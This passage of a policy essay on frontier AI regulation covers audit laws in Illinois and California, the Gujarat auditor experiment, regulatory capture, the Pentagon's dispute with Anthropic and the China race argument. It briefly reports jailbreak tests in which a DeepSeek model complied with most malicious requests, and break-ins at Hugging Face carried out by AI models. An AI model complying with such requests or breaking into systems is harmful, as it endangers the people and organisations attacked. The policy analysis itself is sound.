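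- In an early draft, certification was a defence to liability, so the patient would have lost.
- In a later draft, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the patient could have won only by proving that it didn't.
- In the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The jury can weigh it along with everything else.

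The early draft would in effect have let the private organisation decide how much care the law required, but the final law leaves that decision to the court.

When the European Commission accepts a standard for the AI Act and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company that meets the standard also meets the corresponding part of the law. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough, so most companies follow the standard. Until such a standard exists for models with systemic risk, developers can rely on the code of practice to show that they comply.

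Buyers and insurers can make a standard compulsory in practice without state help. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI. A hospital can refuse to buy from an uncertified supplier, and an insurer can refuse to cover that supplier. But like the certificates in Responsible Care, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages risk, not how dangerous its models are.

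### Who sits on the committees

The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Its staff draft guidance, invite public comments and decide what to change, and nobody votes on the result. They answer to the Secretary of Commerce. Taxpayers fund CAISI, so it depends less on industry money than other standards bodies do. But it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so developers can withhold access. Its priorities also change with the president: the Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

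In Europe, the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act. Experts nominated by the national bodies draft the standards in a joint committee. The national bodies then vote, and larger countries' votes count for more. Participants mostly pay their own costs, which favours companies that can spare an engineer for years of meetings. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, some of them with EU funding, but they have no vote on the final text.

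The committee has worked mainly on risky uses of AI, such as hiring, and it missed its first deadline in 2025. The code of practice currently matters more for frontier models. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it after hearing from about a thousand participants. Nobody voted on it either, and the developers had separate workshops with the chairs.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The member companies fund it and sit on its board, and their safety staff supply much of the expertise behind its technical reports, for example on how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Forum can't bind anyone, but its reports may influence binding rules because courts and legislators often build on existing industry practice.

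These committees should include the developers' engineers, because few other people understand frontier models as well. But the engineers may control the agenda, and if a standard has a gap, every developer that follows it will still look careful.

California considered a committee with broader membership. Under the June draft of its bill, a seven-member state commission would have written the standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The commission would have included two people from AI businesses, an academic, representatives of civil society and of workers, the head of the state's accountancy board and the Attorney General. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and everything else that AI affects. It preferred established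 standards organisations, which can call on thousands of specialists.

The final law has no commission. A state agency will consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Chamber's concern about expertise was reasonable, but workers and consumers lost their guaranteed seats, and the agency need only consult them "as appropriate".

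### An audit in Illinois, from hiring to a bad finding

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require third-party audits of frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, sets out most of the audit procedure.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have enough authority. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer whose framework never mentions hospital networks could release a model that can break into them and still get a clean audit.

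Vague promises cause a similar problem. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) quotes a typical one, "we may also solicit external expert input", and points out that nobody can meaningfully audit it.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for information that a thief could use, but they make it harder for an auditor to compare this year's documents with last year's or consult a specialist elsewhere.

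The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. An official who suspects that the developer has used a redaction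 to hide a failure would probably have to start an investigation to find out.

A bad audit finding has no automatic consequence. The auditor describes any material departures from the requirements and may recommend improvements, but can't order the developer to make them or hold back a release. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

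Several technology trade groups called the audits premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU center replies that companies have until 2028 to prepare, and that checking a developer against its own framework is a modest task. Both replies are reasonable, but the task is modest because Illinois doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the model is safe, which is what most people would want to know.

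Anthropic proposed a more demanding review in its June 2026 policy framework, which the California committee's analysis quotes. An outside evaluator would examine the developer's most capable models, assess the risks itself and publish a review. The review would cover whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer's main claims. Anthropic also suggests public or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer for money. The best evidence that such funding would matter comes from Indian factories.

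### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Under the scheme's rules, audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. An auditor caught submitting inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

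*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system was largely corrupt. A plant could often buy an audit for less than the measurements cost, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and hardly read them.

The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the work, reports that 233 of them went into a new system while the rest carried on as before. The new system differed in four ways:

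1. The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Each reading had a 20% chance of a re-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement seems to have come from better incentives and not just from more honest auditors.

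The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and re-checking for its audits.

Re-checks alone may not be enough. Suppose a lenient report keeps a client who will pay an auditor $10 million in future fees, and a re-check has a 20% chance of exposing the leniency. On average, the auditor gains by being lenient unless exposure would cost it more than $50 million. If a third party assigns clients to auditors, leniency earns no extra fees, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

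Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell from the experiment whether random assignment would have worked alone. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is unusually easy to re-check because a second agency can take the same measurement at the same place. But two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether an AI model's safeguards are adequate, so re-checks in AI would work better for narrower facts, such as whether the developer ran the tests it reported and whether rerunning them gives similar scores.

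### How the AI schemes compare

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who re-checks the audit? | Who gets the full report? | What can follow a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat experiment** | Chance | A central fund | An independent agency | The regulator | A fine or closure |
| **White House accord** | Each company | Each company | Nobody | The company and its board committee | Whatever the board decides |
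| **Illinois SB 315** | The developer | The developer | Nobody | The developer | The Attorney General can seek a penalty |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | The client, if it wants an audit | Usually the client | Nobody routinely, though the state can investigate auditors | The client | Neither law sets a consequence for the client |

The AI schemes resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. Under the White House accord, the auditor has even less outside support than Gujarat's auditors had, because no regulator receives the report. Plants in the experiment presumably cleaned up because they expected accurate readings to reach a regulator that could close them. An honest audit that goes only to the company's board can't have that effect unless the board wants to act.

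Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article about the accord, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who can do them, but the question is a good one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 partly answered it for American accounting by creating a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that the idea was not adopted.

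California has started by regulating auditors. SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, became law on 9 September 2026 as chapters 179 and 178 of that year's statutes. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* gives the same date for SB 813. By January 2028, a state agency must set out how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" and how it can lose that status. The digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors, due by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law.

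Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits, with the results going to the Attorney General, but the legislature removed that requirement, and New York removed a similar one from the RAISE Act. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors, and its first audits are due a year before California's register is required. A developer could choose to use a California-approved auditor for its Illinois audit, which would make both the Illinois and California laws more useful.

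AB 1405's rule against auditors taking jobs with clients also became weaker. An early version barred them from doing so for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer, where the pay is probably much better, can therefore apply as soon as the report is finished.

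The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let each large developer hire its own licensed evaluator. The revised bill has a clause on assigning evaluators, the part of the Gujarat system that the other schemes lack. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the clause would work best if a public body assigned the evaluators, developers couldn't have them replaced for being strict, and they were paid from a common fund. Random assignment would also need enough qualified evaluators, because with only two or three, each would soon be assigned to the same developer again.

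### What employees may tell an evaluator

An evaluator can't ask for a document without knowing that something like it exists. Evaluators often have to learn this from employees, who might mention, for instance, that a team ran a second test with worse results. An evaluator with broad formal access can therefore still miss a lot if employees are afraid to talk.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

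The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts don't establish who is right. A developer needs rules about what its staff tell outsiders, since an evaluator may learn things that would help a rival or a hacker. But the dismissals could make METR's work harder even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who believes colleagues lost their jobs partly because of how they talked to METR will probably ask a manager before answering its next question. The manager can then decide what METR finds out. OpenAI's September promise to give evaluators the same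 access as employees would not prevent this, because it doesn't protect the employees who talk to them.

Whistleblower laws offer limited help. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell public authorities, or colleagues with the power to respond, about serious dangers, but it doesn't list private evaluators as recipients of protected reports. Illinois has adopted California's protections. AB 1405 protects whistleblowers who work for the auditor, but they usually know much less than the developer's own staff.

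An audit law could let evaluators interview staff in private and forbid the developer to punish honest answers. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would do part of this by giving licensed auditors access to personnel as well as documents. Anthropic's proposal would help at a later stage by letting evaluators publish concerns about how the developer had behaved during the review, though they would have to keep secrets such as a model's design.

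### Should private regulators compete for developers' business?

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a much bigger role for private checkers. The government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. For example, it might set a maximum rate at which a model's safeguards can fail against people seeking help with a biological weapon. Each private regulator would work out its own tests and rules for meeting that target. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients failed to meet the target.

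Private regulators are attractive because they could pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for developers, and could change their tests without waiting for a legislature. If one regulator found a cheaper way to detect a dangerous capability, developers would have a reason to switch to that regulator. The government would still need experts, but only enough to judge results.

But developers would also have a reason to switch to the most lenient regulator. This happened in Gujarat under the old system, and probably in finance too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

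Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent such leniency by monitoring results and revoking licences. That could work for failures frequent enough to measure, such as successful attempts to get past a safeguard. It is much less reliable for catastrophes, because a careless regulator's clients might go years without one and have the same record as a careful regulator's clients.

How the government pays the private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market and finds that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies can backfire, because companies learn to behave just well enough to avoid being caught and regulators then have little reason to invest in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The government would need a way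 to discover what they missed, so re-checks would still be necessary.

The first AI-related drafts of SB 813 came close to Hadfield and Clark's plan. They let the state approve private bodies that could certify models and withdraw the certificates, and they offered participating developers protection from lawsuits. The final law still lets the state approve private bodies, but it doesn't offer that protection or require developers to use them. A developer might still want a good audit to show to a jury or a customer, but one that expects a bad audit can choose not to order it.

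Randomly assigning developers to regulators would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but it would also remove the reward regulators get for doing better work. A government could keep some of that reward by assigning more developers to the regulators whose findings are most often confirmed when others repeat their tests. Regulators would then compete to be accurate, and developers would have no say in which regulators were assigned more work.

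## Whether regulation strengthens incumbents, the executive or foreign rivals

Taking a decision away from a developer's executives helps the public only if it passes to someone better suited to make it. Opponents of frontier AI laws expect such laws to shift power to the largest developers or the president, or to give China the lead in AI. The premises of each objection can be tested separately.

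### Rules that suit the largest developers

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a lot to each established company, or incumbent, but costs each customer only a little, so the companies are more likely to organise than the customers. Stigler found that American states in the early 1930s tended to set lower weight limits for trucks where trucks were a greater threat to railways.

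Applied to frontier AI, the argument has three premises:

1. Complying costs about the same whatever a company's size, so it burdens small companies most.
2. Large developers have the most influence over what the rules require.
3. The rules therefore keep out new competitors without making AI models much safer.

Suppose a safety framework, incident reports and an audit cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, 4% for one that takes in $500 million and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. If all three had to comply, the smallest might have to sell itself to a larger rival.

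The best-known evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology vendors, such as providers of advertising tools, more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of vendors by 15% for EU residents. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. The economists' presentation, *Privacy & market concentration*, suggests two reasons: larger companies can spend more on compliance, and websites may prefer large vendors because their products are better. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

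Frontier AI laws avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies. The $500 million revenue thresholds in California and New York would spare the $50 million company in the example most of the cost. A growing company's compliance costs jump when it crosses the threshold, but the cost of training a frontier model is a far bigger obstacle. An economist interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* said it makes little sense to worry about regulation keeping out newcomers when a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

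Thresholds don't stop customers from favouring big suppliers, though, as websites did under the GDPR. A hospital might prefer a large developer with an official audit to a startup that is legally exempt from audits.

#### Who shapes the rules

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for the second premise on the grounds that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how industry influences policy. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel in fifteen of the interviews, and lobbying and other advocacy in thirteen. But most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. Most did not think American AI policy had been captured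 yet.

These interviews are old for such a fast-moving industry. One expert doubted that developers were seeking protection from competitors, on the grounds that they had yet to make much money from their products, which is no longer true of the leading companies. Wei and colleagues also did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

A former congressional staffer described a subtler kind of self-interest, in which a large company supports a law that makes its existing practices compulsory because the law costs it little and forces competitors to spend more. SB 53 fits this description, since the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks. But safety laws are also meant to make other companies adopt good practices. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public interest, so a large developer's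 support is not enough to condemn a rule.

Public comments offer some evidence about industry influence on AI regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, at least in public comments. The study did not cover private meetings, which have no published transcripts and where companies may have more influence.

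In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. But they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and an article about lobbying doesn't show that the lobbying worked.

Other industries could capture an AI regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, health-care companies, universities and many others, who might use a central regulator to protect themselves. This is a good reason to limit a frontier regulator to catastrophic risks, because lawyers who want to stop chatbots from drafting wills, for example, would get little help from an agency that can act only against mass-casualty dangers.

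### Lobbying and campaign money

Most of the large sums announced for the 2026 elections were meant to oppose AI regulation. If large developers mainly wanted regulation to keep out rivals, they would probably be spending money to support it.

Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates), said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework in place of differing state laws, and it campaigned against congressional candidate Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up separate funds to support state politicians friendly to the AI industry. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million through these funds.

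Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. The gift was about a tenth of the other two sums combined, although Public First Action has other donors.

This spending fits the fear that industry will secure weak rules better than it fits Stigler's account of railways using regulation against competitors. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in startups, so it has a reason to oppose burdens on new companies as well as established ones. Anthropic's spending could serve both its stated concern about safety and its commercial interest, since the company already does much of what the laws require. Whichever side wins, money from the AI industry will have helped elect some of the people who write the rules.

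Direct lobbying is also lopsided. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Consumer groups that want stronger rules have to compete with them for officials' time.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees approve parts of a new design on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The plane had new software that could automatically push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

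The House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know this when they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure.

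This is a serious warning for any AI law that lets developers, or the checkers they hire, do most of the inspection. But it is a stronger argument for better supervision than for leaving the decision to the company. In December 2020 Congress kept the delegation system but gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

Regulators could also ground the plane once the danger was clear. China did so the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. Under a voluntary commitment, nobody outside the developer has comparable power over a frontier model.

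### The administration's dispute with Anthropic

A government that can block a model could use this power to punish a critic or spare an ally. It might also force a developer to supply a model on the government's terms. This objection holds only if officials would abuse such a power and courts and other safeguards wouldn't stop them in time. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tests both conditions.

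The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts:

- **July 2025:** The Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade the Pentagon to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.
- **Autumn 2025:** The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two.
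- **24 February 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.
- **26 February:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
- **27 February:** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
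- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the designation used two separate statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

#### Two courts, two results

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had relied on a four-page memo, which described a risk that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government didn't contradict this. The government then switched to arguing that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update.

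Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

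The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, 2–1, on 25 September in the case about the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work.

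The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the military's need to manage its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

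The government has a reasonable argument, which Thayer (2026) makes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a supplier of essential technology shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. Elected officials, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to voters for how the army fights. Refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms would have been an ordinary choice of supplier, but the orders of 27 February went much further by threatening the company's business with customers who had no military reason to drop it.

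#### What the dispute says about AI laws

The administration punished Anthropic without an AI safety law. It used purchasing laws meant to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems, and it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which dates from 1950. Leaving frontier AI unregulated therefore doesn't protect developers from political pressure.

The case still supports the first premise of the objection. Lin found that officials stretched a legal power to make an example of a critic. A new power to suspend models would give them another way to do this. The second premise is partly true. Lin first blocked the orders on 26 March, 27 days after the president's announcement, but her final ruling took another five months. A 45-day emergency suspension of a model could expire before a court reached a final decision, so a developer would need a very fast hearing.

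How broadly a statute is worded also matters. The two courts considered much the same fear of sabotage, but the appeals court gave the Pentagon more room to act on it. A law that lets officials act against any "national security risk" will be harder to challenge than one that requires a specific finding about what a model can do.

### Safeguards against an abusive government

An independent agency would somewhat reduce the president's influence over decisions about models. But President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, despite a law that limited the grounds for removing them. A statute may therefore not be enough to keep an agency independent.

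Published reasons can help courts check official decisions. Lin could compare the Pentagon's written explanation with its emails, and the mismatch helped Anthropic win. Requiring officials to write down the evidence before they act would make it harder to invent a reason afterwards. This would help less if officials could classify most of the evidence, which is likely in cases involving weapons or hacking.

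Courts are much better at correcting unfair orders than unfair inaction. If an official suspends a critic's model over a flaw, the developer can sue. But if the official ignores the same flaw in an ally's model, there is no order to challenge, and the people at risk may not know the flaw exists.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed to remedy this by giving a public-interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and sue or prosecute as the regulator can. For example, a patients' group could read test results showing that a model can break into hospital networks, ask why the regulator had done nothing, and take the developer to court. Companies might try to win over the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its role.

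This would be difficult to arrange for frontier AI because the group's staff would need security clearance, and a group that opposed the technology altogether might try to delay every release. Those problems seem manageable if a court can dismiss weak cases and the group sees secret material only under strict rules. None of the laws in California, New York or Illinois gives an outside group anything close to these rights.

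### Would rules give the lead to China?

According to Wei and colleagues, companies regularly tell American policymakers that they must avoid regulating AI to win an "AI arms race" with China. The companies' interest in this argument doesn't make it wrong, but it holds only if the rules would materially slow American developers, Chinese developers would not slow down as well, and an American lead makes the world safer.

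#### How much the rules would slow developers

Disclosure rules probably delay AI development very little. American companies kept releasing stronger models throughout SB 53's first year. A power to suspend models or require long tests could cause much longer delays.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Suppose a law adds a month of testing before each release. If American developers can work on the next model during that month, every release comes a month late, and the lead falls once, to six months. If each delay also holds up the next model, the lead shrinks by a month each time and is gone after seven models. Rules that restrict training or internal use therefore threaten the lead more than rules about release, even though the 2026 break-ins happened during internal use.

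#### Whether Chinese developers are free to race

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service able to influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the government can keep a chatbot off the market, which no American federal agency can do under an AI safety law. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

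China does regulate its AI companies through these rules, but the rules don't make developers as careful as an American safety law might. They are largely about political control, and require services to uphold "core socialist values". They also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a dangerous model for internal use with few obligations.

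Limited access to chips has probably constrained Chinese developers more than regulation has. In 2024 the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, said its problem was the American embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. If that is right, export controls can protect part of the American lead while American developers spend time on safety. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress might slow them somewhat too, though nobody knows by how much.

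#### Whether the lead makes anyone safer

Some evidence suggests that it matters who builds the best models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The test is more than a year old, and the centre is officially tasked with promoting American AI, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A country with the best models might also gain a military advantage, which would worry its rivals regardless of the models' safeguards.

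A lead improves safety only if developers use it for precautions, such as testing a model for longer. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay a highly capable model if the company is well ahead of its competitors. If American companies treat their lead as a reason to move faster, it gives the public no extra protection against their mistakes. American companies' models carried out the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, and a longer lead over China would not have prevented them.

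Some safety rules would also protect America's lead over China. A duty to secure model weights is one example, because a thief who copied an American model's weights could give a rival the results of years of research in a day. The argument that regulation helps China is therefore weak against duties to disclose risks and secure models, but it is much more serious against long mandatory delays that bind only American developers.

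### The same dangers under voluntary commitments

Under voluntary commitments, incumbents already make the decisions, so they don't need to capture a regulator. Startups avoid compliance costs, but a law with a well-designed threshold can also spare them most of those costs. Voluntary commitments can also shape later laws. Experts told Wei and colleagues that company pledges were setting the agenda for regulation, and under the White House accord, six large companies meet regularly to develop safety standards. If those standards become law, incumbents will have written much of that law before any legislature debated it.

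American developers would lose less ground to Chinese ones under a voluntary pledge than under a law, mainly because a company can drop the pledge when it starts to hurt. Dropping it protects the American lead but also removes the restraint. A law can hold all American companies to the same delay, so none loses customers to a domestic rival for being careful.

The danger from the executive is the hardest to compare. With no statute, a president can still reward companies that sign an accord and threaten those that don't, and a company can't appeal against a threat that never becomes an order. A narrow law would give the company a right to written reasons and court review. But a new power to suspend models would add to the powers that the administration used against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act's clause against other federal restrictions covers only those imposed for imminent catastrophic risk.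 The Pentagon designated Anthropic for a different reason, the risk of sabotage in the Pentagon's own systems, so the clause would probably not have stopped it. Congress would also have to narrow the older purchasing laws to prevent a repeat.
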